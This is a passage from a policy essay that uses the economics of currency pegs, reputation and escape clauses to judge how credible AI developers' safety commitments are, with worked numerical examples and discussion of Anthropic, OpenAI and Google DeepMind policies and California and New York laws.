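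The British case suggests looking at what replaces a withdrawn AI commitment. A new rule that outsiders can check as easily as the old one is a better sign than a statement of values. But Britain's inflation target mostly had to reassure people about the country's own economy, whereas a new AI policy also has to protect people who never dealt with the company.

### Pegs that nobody attacked

By August 1993, speculators had attacked almost every currency tied to Germany's except the Dutch guilder and the Austrian schilling. These two pegs were probably strong, because both countries had followed German policy closely for years. The lack of attacks alone doesn't prove this, since a weak peg can also escape attack if nothing has yet made it hard to keep.

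Klein and Shambaugh could not identify governments that tried to peg and failed within the year, so their data leave out some of the shortest-lived pegs. Studies of speculative attacks tend to miss strong pegs instead, because they include only the pegs that speculators thought worth attacking. If speculators choose well, pegs in general are safer than the ones in these studies.

Years without an attack are at least some evidence that a currency peg is sound, because traders with money at stake have examined it and left it alone. AI safety commitments get much less of this scrutiny, so years without a challenge are even weaker evidence that they would hold under pressure.

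### Regularities in the record

Pegs are most at risk when they conflict with something else the government badly wants or needs. High inflation, unemployment and failing banks have all created such conflicts. Large reserves gave Hong Kong time, but reserves did not save a peg once the government no longer wanted to spend them. It is therefore worth tracking what a developer gives up to keep an AI commitment, and whether that sacrifice is growing.

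Surviving one attack is only modest evidence that a peg will survive the next. After a successful defence, Sweden's peg held for another two months, France's for ten months, and Argentina's for about six years. Hong Kong's peg survived attacks in 1997 and 1998.

Official assurances have been poor evidence that a peg would hold. A senior Swiss central banker called the limit on the franc a cornerstone of policy three days before the bank dropped it. Officials can hardly admit doubt, because doing so would start the run they fear. An AI company has more freedom to be honest, since few people could make a quick profit from learning that it might drop a safety policy next month. Fear of a run is therefore a weak excuse for a company that refuses to discuss what would make it drop the policy.

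## What makes a commitment believed

A promise's credibility is the probability that informed observers give to its being kept. Investors who distrusted official assurances about a pegged currency still had to estimate the peg's credibility to decide whether to hold the currency. The Bank of England's *Credibility and monetary policy* (1995) similarly calls a monetary strategy credible if the public expects the government to do what it has announced.

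A commitment's credibility depends on the promisor's character, its circumstances and what it would lose by backing out. Character means how much the promisor cares about keeping its word and about the aims behind the promise. Circumstances include unemployment for a government or a shrinking lead for an AI developer. A company may break a promise its leaders made sincerely when its money runs out, or keep an easy one for years without caring about it.

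### Building a reputation

In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983), Barro and Gordon showed how the public can trust a government to keep inflation low even when it is tempted to inflate. In their model, people believe the government's promise of low inflation as long as the government keeps it. If the government breaks its promise, people expect high inflation the following year.

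Let D be the inflation rate the government would choose without a promise, P the rate it promises, and q the weight it gives next year compared with this year. Breaking the promise brings a gain this year proportional to (D − P)² and a loss next year proportional to q(D² − P²). People believe the promise only if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which requires

P ≥ D(1 − q)/(1 + q)

If D is 10 percent, the lowest inflation rate the government can credibly promise is about 0.5 percent when q is 0.9 and 3.3 percent when q is 0.5. So a promise can be too ambitious to believe, and those who care little about the future can make fewer believable promises. A developer that expects the next year to decide the whole AI race may care very little about its reputation afterwards.

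Exchange-rate commitments show a similar effect when a currency is about to be replaced. *The EMS, the EMU, and the Transition to a Common Currency* (1991) argues that a central bank about to give up its own currency loses little reputation by devaluing first. Lenders and workers foresee this and ask for higher interest and wages. The paper found growing gaps between Italy and Germany in long-term interest rates, prices and wages. The Maastricht Treaty later gave governments a reason not to devalue by barring countries that had recently done so from joining the common currency. Customers or regulators could give AI developers a similar reason to keep their promises by limiting future contracts or licences to those that had done so.

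In Backus and Driffill's *Inflation and Reputation* (1985), observers don't know whether a government really wants low inflation or only pretends to. A pretender behaves well at first because a good reputation is useful, so good conduct is informative only if a pretender might have acted differently. Suppose observers start with even odds that a government is sincere. If a pretender would have kept inflation low this year with a probability of 60 percent, low inflation raises the chance of sincerity from 50 to 62.5 percent. If a pretender would certainly have kept it low, observers learn nothing, and the same is true of an AI developer's if-then commitment that no model has yet triggered.

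### Tying one's hands

A promisor can also make itself more believable by publicly increasing what it would lose by breaking its promise. Giavazzi and Pagano (1988) asked in *The Advantage of Tying One's Hands* why countries with high inflation would join Europe's exchange rate system. Inflation made their exports less competitive, and periodic changes in official exchange rates only partly offset this. Italy's costs rose 11 percent relative to Germany's between 1978 and 1986, after allowing for its devaluations. The public knew about this penalty, so it had a reason to expect lower inflation.

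In their model, inflation t years after a realignment is

π(t) = (1/a)[c − (h/ρ)(1 − e^(−ρ(T − t)))]

Here T is the number of years between realignments, a is the government's dislike of inflation, c is its gain from surprising people with inflation, h is its concern for exporters, and ρ is how heavily it discounts the future. If a = h = 1, c = 10 and ρ = 0.1, a country outside the system has 10 percent inflation. Inside it, with realignments every five years, inflation starts at about 6 percent and rises back to 10 percent just before the next realignment. With realignments every two years, it starts at about 8 percent.

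The discipline weakens as the next realignment approaches, because the government will not have to live with the consequences for long. Similarly, a safety policy may do little to restrain a developer that expects to rewrite it in three months. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in under three years, which is a reason to ask how long each commitment was meant to last, although some of the changes may have been improvements.

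Giavazzi and Pagano also noticed that a country that accepts the penalty can gradually run out of reserves. If each realignment only restores competitiveness to its normal level, exports are too expensive the rest of the time. The country has to start each period with an unusually cheap currency to make up for the losses that follow.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea of costly signals to AI. These are statements or actions that harm the sender if it fails to follow through. Public commitments to test models are an example of "tying hands", because the developer suffers later if it breaks them. Building test facilities is a sunk cost, paid at the start, while ongoing checks on how data centres use AI chips are an installment cost, paid over the years. Research into more interpretable models is a reducible cost, because the developer may earn some of the money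 back.

Money a company has already spent on a commitment is useful evidence that it is sincere, since an insincere company would rather not spend it. But that money is gone whether or not the company keeps its word, so it gives the company no further reason to do so. A penalty for breaking the commitment does give it a reason, and a company that keeps its word pays nothing.

### Why a tough defence can lower credibility

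Keeping a promise under pressure can make the next one harder to believe, contrary to most models of reputation. Drazen and Masson (1994) showed this in *Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers*, using a model in which a government keeps its exchange-rate peg in good times and devalues if unemployment gets too high. Refusing to devalue in a slump suggests that the government is firm, but it also leaves more people out of work. If unemployment is slow to fall, even a firm government may give in the following year.

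A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two effects work against each other. Observers think the government is equally likely to be firm, and willing to accept up to 4 points of extra unemployment to save its peg, or soft, and willing to accept only 2. Each year, a slump adds between 0 and 5 points, with every amount equally likely. A firm government therefore has an 80 percent chance of keeping the peg and a soft one has a 40 percent chance, so the peg's credibility is 60 percent.

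This year's slump adds 3 points, and the government doesn't devalue. Everyone now knows that it is firm. If a share d of the extra unemployment lasts into next year, the peg will survive a new slump of up to 4 − 3d points. Its credibility is therefore

(4 − 3d)/5

The last column below assumes that a devaluation would have removed the extra unemployment, but shown the government to be soft.

| Share of unemployment that lasts | Credibility after defending the peg | Credibility of a new peg after devaluing |
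|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% |
| One-third | 60% | 40% |
| Two-thirds | 40% | 40% |
| All | 20% | 40% |

If more than a third of the unemployment lasts, the defence lowers credibility below the original 60 percent, even though nobody doubts the government's character any more. If more than two-thirds lasts, observers would have more faith in a soft government that had devalued and pegged again than in this one.

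Masson and Drazen tested the idea using the gap between French and German interest rates and found support for it. From 1987 to 1993, higher French unemployment on balance made the franc's peg less credible, even though holding the peg through it was evidence of the government's resolve.

Masson (1994), in *The Credibility of the United Kingdom's Commitment to the ERM*, used the gap between British and German long-term interest rates to study Britain's membership of the European exchange rate system between 1990 and 1992. He separated doubts about whether the government was truly committed from doubts about whether even a committed government could go on bearing the unemployment. The first kind fell steadily over the period, while the second became more important. An investor in 1992 could therefore believe that British ministers meant what they said and still sell the pound.

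Each study follows one country for a few years, so something else that changed along with unemployment could explain part of the result. But a different kind of test gave a similar result. In *A Simple Test of the Effect of Interest Rate Defense* (2006), Drazen and Hubrich found that raising overnight interest rates strengthened a currency in the short term, but people came to expect a weaker currency a year or more ahead. Investors also wanted more compensation for the risk of holding it.

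### A developer that pauses

A pause can have the same double effect, with the developer's lead in place of jobs. Suppose a developer is 4 months ahead. A firm developer will keep its safety promises as long as it doesn't fall behind, while a soft one will keep them only while it is at least 2 months ahead. Before the next test, a rival's surprise progress will cut the lead by 0 to 5 months, with every amount in that range equally likely. If the developer is equally likely to be firm or soft, the chance that it will keep its next promise is again 60 percent.

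The developer then pauses for 2.5 months, which a soft developer would not have done. The pause cuts its lead to 1.5 months, so the chance that it will keep its next promise falls to 30 percent. If it had refused to pause, observers would have known it was soft, but they would have given its next promise a 40 percent chance because its lead would have been intact.

Unemployment eventually falls as people find work, but a developer's lost lead doesn't come back by itself. In this example, the developer has to regain 1.5 months before the next test to be as credible as it was at the start. It might do so if rivals also slowed down, and finishing safeguards during the pause could make the next promise easier to keep. Nobody has tested the model on AI companies, but it suggests asking how a delay that sets a company back, such as Anthropic's postponed training run, affects what the company can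 do next.

It is also better for a developer to give evidence of its intentions in ways that preserve most of the lead it needs to act on them. For example, it can let inspectors examine its safeguards or agree to pay a large sum if it breaks its word.

### Reading belief from prices

The interest rate gap between two currencies needs some correction before it can be used to measure how far investors believe in a peg. Europe's exchange rate system let currencies move within a band, so investors might expect a franc near the weak edge to recover. *French-German Interest Rate Differentials and Time-Varying Realignment Risk* corrected short-term interest gaps from 1987 to 1991 for these expected movements. It used the gap between French and German long-term government bond yields as a second measure.

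The correction can matter a lot. Suppose French rates are 1 point above German ones and investors expect the franc to rise by 0.5 percent within its band over the year. Together, the extra interest and the expected rise offset an expected loss of 1.5 percent from realignments. If a realignment would cut the franc's value by 5 percent, its probability is 30 percent, compared with 20 percent without the correction. Some of the interest gap may also be a reward for bearing risk, which would make the true probability lower.

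Forecasting panels and prediction markets come closest to such a measure for AI pledges, but forecasters should estimate both the chance that a pledge's condition will arise and the chance that the developer will then comply. Suppose they give a 5 percent chance that a developer will release a dangerous model this year in breach of its policy. If there is only a 10 percent chance that the developer will have such a model, the forecast implies a 50 percent chance that it would breach the policy if it had one. Forecasters also need to agree beforehand whether rewriting the policy counts as breaking it.

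Private surveys of staff could draw on better information, though loyalty or fear may bias their answers. Contracts are harder to fake, and a customer that signs up for a new model every quarter probably doesn't expect a long pause.

### How companies have kept their promises

A company's record is the most obvious evidence of its character, but AI companies have often made promises that outsiders can't check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never received the promised share and that OpenAI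 had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

OpenAI's promise included no schedule and no public accounts, so the company could have argued that most of the computing power was still to come. The promised amount was also fixed, so if the company's computing power later grew tenfold, that amount would be 2 percent of the new total.

The largest study of compliance covers a different set of promises, the voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored every company on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately and agreed on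 about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, and Apple scored lowest at 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45. The first group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers scored higher because their ordinary business already fitted the commitments better.

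Companies did worst at showing how they protect model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none scored above two-thirds. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17 percent for this commitment, but its results section gives 22.9 percent. Only the lower figure is possible, because the average would be 20.8 percent even if the other five companies all scored two-thirds.

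A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so some may have good security that they prefer not to describe. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

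The scores can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because there is no comparison with what the companies would have done without them. A single round of scoring also can't show whether companies were improving or retreating. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported a third-party review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. That is more direct evidence than the scores against relying on companies' promises. But a judgement of any one company also needs to count the commitments it kept or strengthened, and how much each commitment mattered.

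### What a law adds

A law can make it harder to abandon a promise that would otherwise depend on reputation alone. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places its main duties on developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using over 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They can change the framework, but must publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. They must not mislead the public about whether they are complying. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

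New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on the same kind of company. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A federal override could remove the duties in both states.

The duty to follow one's own framework resembles a proposal in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021). In its model, two developers race for a prize. An unsafe developer moves faster than a safe one but may lose everything in a disaster. If it moves 1.5 times as fast and the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent, both developers would be better off being safe, yet they tend to end up unsafe. Punishing every unsafe developer helps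 in that range but discourages useful risk-taking when the danger is lower. Letting developers agree to be safe, and punishing only those who break the agreement, avoids this problem.

The model counts only developers' gains and losses, so its "useful" risks might look very different to outsiders. It also assumes a developer can refuse any commitment. California requires large developers to have a framework but lets them decide much of its content, so a company worried about penalties can write a vaguer one.

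Critics can reasonably reply that the fines are tiny. A developer that earns an extra $100 million a month by releasing a model early would recover $1 million in about seven hours. But the fine is only part of the exit cost. Let F be the fine, R the other damage from being caught, such as resignations and lost contracts, and d the chance of being caught. The expected exit cost is then

C = d(F + R)

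Suppose R is $50 million and, without a law, d is 20 percent. The expected exit cost is then $10 million. If reporting duties and whistleblower protection raise d to 60 percent, and the fine is $1 million, the expected exit cost rises to $30.6 million. The fine accounts for only $0.6 million of the increase. In this example, the law would stop a company from breaking a promise to gain $20 million, but not to gain $300 million. The law would have almost no effect if customers and staff didn't care, because R would be close to zero.

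Courts might add to R. Wildeford points out that judges often decide whether a company was negligent by looking at what others in its industry do. If most developers adopt a safeguard, a company that drops it could face claims after an accident that are much larger than any fine in these laws. It has less reason to fear a lawsuit if its rivals have dropped the safeguard too.

Much larger fines could deter more of the breaches that are deliberate, but they can backfire when a promisor has no choice but to break its promise. *Tough Policies, Incredible Policies?* (Neut and Velasco, 2003) models governments that sometimes have to devalue because they can't raise enough tax. A penalty paid from the public budget then forces an even larger devaluation. Lenders foresee this and charge more interest, which makes a crisis more likely. A developer that couldn't afford the security it had promised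 would be in a similar position if a fine took the money it needed to catch up. The $1 million fine is far too small to do that to a company with $500 million in revenue, so there is room to raise it.

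## Escape clauses

A promisor that expects to be forced to abandon its promise one day can publish an escape clause with it, a term that allows departure from the promise under named conditions. A government that allows for emergencies may keep its promise not to devalue its currency for longer than one that promises never to devalue, even though the clause seems to make the promise weaker.

### Why an exception can help

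Robert Flood and Peter Isard argued in 1989 that a central bank can do better with a simple rule it can override in rare emergencies than with a strict rule or no rule. Overriding the rule has to carry a penalty, or the bank would do it too often. In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and can dismiss the banker if it accepts a penalty. The banker can keep inflation low in ordinary times, when dismissal isn't worth the penalty, but gives way to the government in an extreme slump, when it would be.

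The earlier model of a government that wants more jobs can show the size of the gain. As before, a, b and k are all 1, and the exit cost is now 2. Bad luck, u, is zero in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth an emergency raises it to 4. A government that devalues only in emergencies then chooses a devaluation of (5 + E)/2. Unions can't foresee which year will bring one, so the devaluation they expect is

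E = 0.1 × (5 + E)/2, or about 0.26

The government's losses are:

| What the government does | Ordinary year | Emergency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never devalues | 1 | 25 | 3.4 |
| Makes no promise and devalues every year | 2.9 | 20.5 | 4.6 |
| Devalues only in emergencies, as people expect | 1.6 | 15.9 | 3.0 |

The exception does some harm in ordinary years, because unions ask for slightly higher wages in case an emergency comes, but it prevents much more harm when one does.

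The top row also makes the absolute promise look better than it is, because it assumes that the government keeps it. The government would gain 12.5 by devaluing in the emergency, so it would break the promise unless its exit cost was higher than 12.5. With an emergency about once every ten years, the absolute promise would last about ten years. The promise with an exception could survive many emergencies, because the government had told people to expect a devaluation in each one.

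### Gold in wartime

Before 1914, Britain, France and the United States promised to exchange their money for gold at a fixed price. *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, by Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland, describes this promise as a contingent rule. A government could abandon the fixed price during a war, on the understanding that it would restore the original price afterwards. Britain stopped paying out gold in 1797, during its wars with revolutionary France, and resumed at the old price in 1821. The United States stopped during its Civil War and resumed in 1879.

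The exception was useful because people expected the return to gold. *Monetary Policy Regimes, the Gold Standard, and the Great Depression* explains that a government could print money and sell debt during a war because the public understood that it would eventually repay in gold or in paper that had regained its value. At one point in 1864, a gold dollar cost more than two paper ones. Someone who bought paper dollars at half price that year and held them until 1879 doubled their money, a gain of about 5 percent a year. People who believed in the return therefore had a reason to hold the paper, which helped support its value.

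Going back could be painful, because prices had risen during the war and had to fall again. According to *The Suspension of the Gold Standard as Sustainable*, countries resumed without devaluing after 24 of 38 suspensions. In the other 14, anyone who had counted on the old price lost money. Bordo and Kydland add that outside the leading countries, governments often treated the rule more as a desirable goal than as a constraint.

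### An exception that people expect too often

An escape clause can also cause the break it was meant to prevent, as Obstfeld showed in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1997). A well-designed clause makes a country better off in principle. But when a government's credibility is limited, a system that lets it devalue but penalizes it politically for doing so can leave the country far worse off than an irrevocably fixed rate.

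In the same example, suppose unions come to believe that the government will use its exception every year, emergency or not. They then expect an average devaluation of 1.4. Devaluing in an ordinary year now gains the government 2.88, more than its exit cost of 2, so it devalues every year, as they expected. Its average loss is 6.6, almost twice the loss from never devaluing. It is also worse off than if it had made no promise, because it incurs the exit cost every year and gets nothing for it.

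An exit cost above 2.88 removes this danger. The government would then keep the peg in ordinary years even if unions expected a devaluation, so they would have no reason to keep expecting one. But above about 5.8, the country would be better off with a government that never devalued, and above about 14, the government would never use the exception. An exit cost of 4 avoids these problems, with an average loss of 3.2.

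### What makes a clause sound

An escape clause needs an external trigger that others can check. If a government could declare an emergency whenever it liked, without penalty, it would do so in ordinary years too, and people would soon ignore the promise. War worked as a trigger for suspending the gold standard because everyone could see it and no government was likely to start one just to print money.

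Using the clause should also carry a penalty, especially if the trigger is hard to check. The government in Lohmann's model never has to define an extreme slump, because it would dismiss the banker only in a slump bad enough to justify the penalty. If outsiders could check the trigger perfectly, only false claims would need a penalty.

Britain's government once attached such a cost to exceptions that it had not announced in advance. The Bank Charter Act of 1844 limited how many banknotes the Bank of England could issue and had no exception for emergencies. In the panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, the government promised to protect the Bank from the legal consequences of exceeding the limit, but only if the Bank charged borrowers very high interest, 8 percent in 1847 and 10 percent in the later panics. The Bank exceeded the limit only in 1857, because the government's promise alone calmed people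 in the other two panics. The Bank also had to ask the government first, so it could not decide alone what counted as an emergency.

People must also believe that the promisor will return to its promise. In the example, the trusted government with an exception loses about 3 a year, compared with 4.6 for the government with no promise. If people stopped believing in the peg after one emergency, the government would lose an extra 1.6 in every later year.

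AI safety policies fit these conditions less easily than the gold standard did. Most of the AI clauses depend on what rivals do, and those rivals may be waiting to see what the developer does, whereas a country at war did not push its neighbours into suspending gold by suspending it first. The emergency that triggers an AI clause may also be permanent, unlike a war, because a rival cannot recall a dangerous model that people have already downloaded.

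### The clauses in AI safety policies

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had an exception for an "extreme emergency". GovAI quotes the company's example, in which "a clearly bad actor" is scaling up AI so recklessly that it will probably cause a global catastrophe unless it is stopped, and AI would help stop it. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. The exception was nearly as narrow as the gold standard's exception for war, but much harder to check.

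The second version, in October 2024, broadened the exception to cover an ordinary competitor. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without "equivalent" protections. It would then invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

Many readers missed the exception, which was in a footnote. The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) states the promise to hold back without adequate safeguards, but does not mention rivals. Karnofsky concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". If people don't know about an exception, they will think the company has broken its word when it uses the exception.

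Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out when the company must hold back instead of when it may relax. It mostly concerns "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic still listed this version as its current policy on 2 December 2026.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
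| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and to delay as needed until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

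The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay if it is neither clearly ahead nor sure that every rival is careful, although the company writes that it would strongly consider doing so. This is probably the usual situation, because the leading American developers are only a few months apart and it is hard to be sure about every rival. If there were five rivals, each with an independent 80 percent chance of showing that its safeguards were strong, the chance that all five would succeed would be 33 percent.

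OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to lower its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that the rival had done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

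Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was vaguer. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did something similar. Both companies revise these documents, so later versions may differ.

The scores below are rough judgements, from 0 (feature missing) to 3 (feature strong). For Appendix A, "using" the clause means going ahead without a delay.

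| Clause | Outside trigger that others can check | Cost of using it | Credible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold standard in wartime (leading countries) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Appendix A, 2026 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Among the AI policies, OpenAI's scores highest for its trigger because outsiders can test a system once a rival has released it, although OpenAI itself decides whether the safeguards are comparable. Appendix A of Anthropic's policy scores 2 for return because its duties apply again whenever the same situation recurs. It scores 2 for cost because, elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the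 risk that rivals already pose. The report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation.

Anthropic's trigger has already proved difficult to check. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which the company reported that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expects from future models. The threshold can be met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In an August report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly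 crossed the threshold by July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they hadn't. The public can't check the November decision because Anthropic has not published all the forecasts behind it.

If a highly capable model is now imminent, Anthropic's duty to delay depends on whether a rival will soon have one too, and Anthropic makes that judgement itself. Anthropic has postponed a training run, but Amodei calls the company's recent steps voluntary and unilateral, so the delay is weak evidence that Appendix A would hold back a company that wanted to go ahead.

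### Two developers with the same exception

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, both promise strict safeguards, and each may relax if the other has probably done so. Both would rather stay strict. Alder thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Birch has secretly relaxed. Then an anonymous report accuses Birch of doing so. Such a report would appear with a probability of 90 percent if Birch had relaxed and 5 percent if it hadn't, so the chance that Birch has relaxed rises to

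(0.1 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 67 percent

Alder relaxes its safety commitment after a false report that Birch has relaxed. Birch sees this and relaxes too. By the time Alder learns that the report was false, Birch really has relaxed, so Alder has a valid reason not to reverse its decision. Alder's response to the false report has made it true, as in a self-fulfilling attack on a currency, except that both companies have followed their published policies at every step.

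If there is a 5 percent chance each quarter of a false report about each company, the chance of at least one within three years is 71 percent. Waiting for a second, independent report of the same quality would reduce this to about 6 percent. It would also reduce the chance of catching a real relaxation from 90 to 81 percent, which seems a small loss.

OpenAI's rule of staying more protective than the rival could even reverse the damage. Suppose Alder and Birch both have safeguards at 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. Alder wrongly believes that Birch has dropped to 6, so it drops to 7. Birch sees this, but the same rule stops it from going below 8. If Birch drops to 8, Alder has to move up to 9 when it finds out, and soon both are back at 10. This works only if both companies follow the rule and can see each other's safeguards. Real safeguards are also much harder to rank than numbers on a scale.

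### Starting strict or starting lower

GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if competitors didn't match it. It now starts lower and will adopt stronger measures only if others do or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two approaches could lead to the same safeguards.

Whether a developer starts with strict safeguards or lower ones matters when the evidence about its rivals is poor. Suppose it wants to be 90 percent sure about them before it changes its safeguards. If it starts strict, it stays strict until it is 90 percent sure that they are lax. If it starts lower, it stays there until it is 90 percent sure that they are strict. When it is less sure than that either way, it keeps the safeguards it started with. Two developers that both start lower could therefore wait for each other indefinitely, even if both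 would be happy to adopt strict safeguards.

Starting with strict commitments also has drawbacks. A developer that must pause when its model becomes dangerous has a reason to avoid finding out that it is. GovAI adds that if the commitment has an exception for when rivals are reckless, the developer has an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the risk is small, even when it isn't. Starting with less strict commitments weakens both incentives, and the company can still set a minimum. Anthropic, for example, has promised to keep at least its current protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do.

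Above that minimum, though, Anthropic calls its recommendations for the industry a "north star", which is uncomfortably close to how the less committed countries treated the gold standard. Developers will usually be unsure about their rivals, so for irreversible harms, starting with a strict commitment is safer if the developer would keep it.

### When the company is the judge

Some critics think that a clause doesn't constrain a company that decides for itself when the clause applies. Appendix A gives them some support, because Anthropic acknowledges there that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its best judgement. A company that wanted to go ahead could nearly always decide that its lead was too small, or that its evidence about one rival was too weak.

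GovAI defends the change mainly as more honest. Anthropic could have left its promise to pause in place, then either paused or used the exception. GovAI thinks it was better to drop the promise and explain why. An engineer choosing an employer, or a legislator deciding whether a law is needed, is better off knowing that a promise is conditional.

A conditional promise deserves credit for the conduct it rules out, not for its honesty, since a company that openly promised nothing would be just as honest. Appendix A does rule out something important, because it bars Anthropic from continuing with a highly capable model while it is clearly ahead, unless it can make a strong case that the risk is contained.

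Governments on the gold standard also judged their own emergencies. This worked because lenders could see whether there was a war and how much gold a paper note would buy, and could charge more interest next time if a government had cheated. Anthropic's policy provides for a limited form of outside checking. When a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, outside reviewers must see an almost complete version and publish any disagreements. Anthropic could also ask them to decide whether one of the situations in Appendix A applies. This would be a small burden, and the public would know if Anthropic went ahead against their answer.

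## Enforcement divided among companies and governments

Many AI safety commitments work only if several companies or governments keep them at the same time. Suppose five developers share a limit on training, and each has a 90 percent chance of keeping it in any given year. If their decisions are independent from each other and from year to year, the chance that all five keep it is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, for one year and 21 percent for three years.

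That figure changes if the developers' decisions are linked. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year of a shared shock, such as a collapse in funding, that makes all five leave, while each developer's overall chance of staying is still 90 percent. The chance that all five stay rises to 72 percent, but the chance that all five leave in the same year also rises, from 1 in 100,000 to at least 1 in 20. If the developers tend to get into trouble at different times, the chance that all five stay can be as low as 50 percent.

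The limit's chance of surviving also depends on whether it can withstand one departure. If the five decide independently, the chance that at least four stay is 92 percent. If the first departure drives out the others, the limit's chance of surviving falls back to 59 percent.

### Germany's private reservation

The members of Europe's exchange rate system all promised to keep their exchange rates within set limits, but they had unequal power to do so. The European Council (1978) set margins of 2.25 percent around the agreed rate between each pair of currencies, and allowed up to 6 percent for currencies that were floating at the time. If the franc fell to its limit against the German mark, the French central bank and Germany's Bundesbank both had to buy francs. France could run out of marks to pay for them, but the Bundesbank could create as many as it wanted.

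The system's strongest defence was therefore Germany's willingness to create marks. Chancellor Willy Brandt had suggested pooling Europe's reserves a few years earlier, as the Bretton Woods system collapsed. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Britain & the origin of the EMS*, unlimited German support would have transformed how markets saw sterling and other weak currencies.

But creating marks to buy francs could cause inflation in Germany, which the Bundesbank had a legal duty to prevent. On 16 November 1978, its president, Otmar Emminger, wrote to Chancellor Helmut Schmidt that the bank assumed the government would protect it if its duty to intervene threatened stable prices at home (Bundesbank, *EMS*, 1978). The government could do so by changing the official exchange rates or, if necessary, by temporarily releasing the bank from its duty to intervene.

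Schmidt met the bank's council two weeks later. The transcript, also in the Bundesbank's *EMS* (1978) papers, shows that he agreed in substance but refused to put the reservation in writing. If it leaked, he said, French and Italian newspapers would attack their own governments for accepting such a dodgy promise from the Germans. He preferred to rely on the legal maxim that nobody has to do more than they can, and added that each party decides for itself what its limit is.

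One council member, Härtl, suggested a compromise: the agreement would call the system an experiment that left each country responsible for its own money. Another, Helmut Schlesinger, worried that because new exchange rates required everyone's consent, Belgium or Ireland could block a change that Germany badly needed.

Germany's partners therefore had a public promise of unlimited help from a bank that privately expected to stop at some point. The papers stayed secret until 2008. The reservation mattered in September 1992, when the Bundesbank pressed for a devaluation of the Italian lira instead of buying lira without limit.

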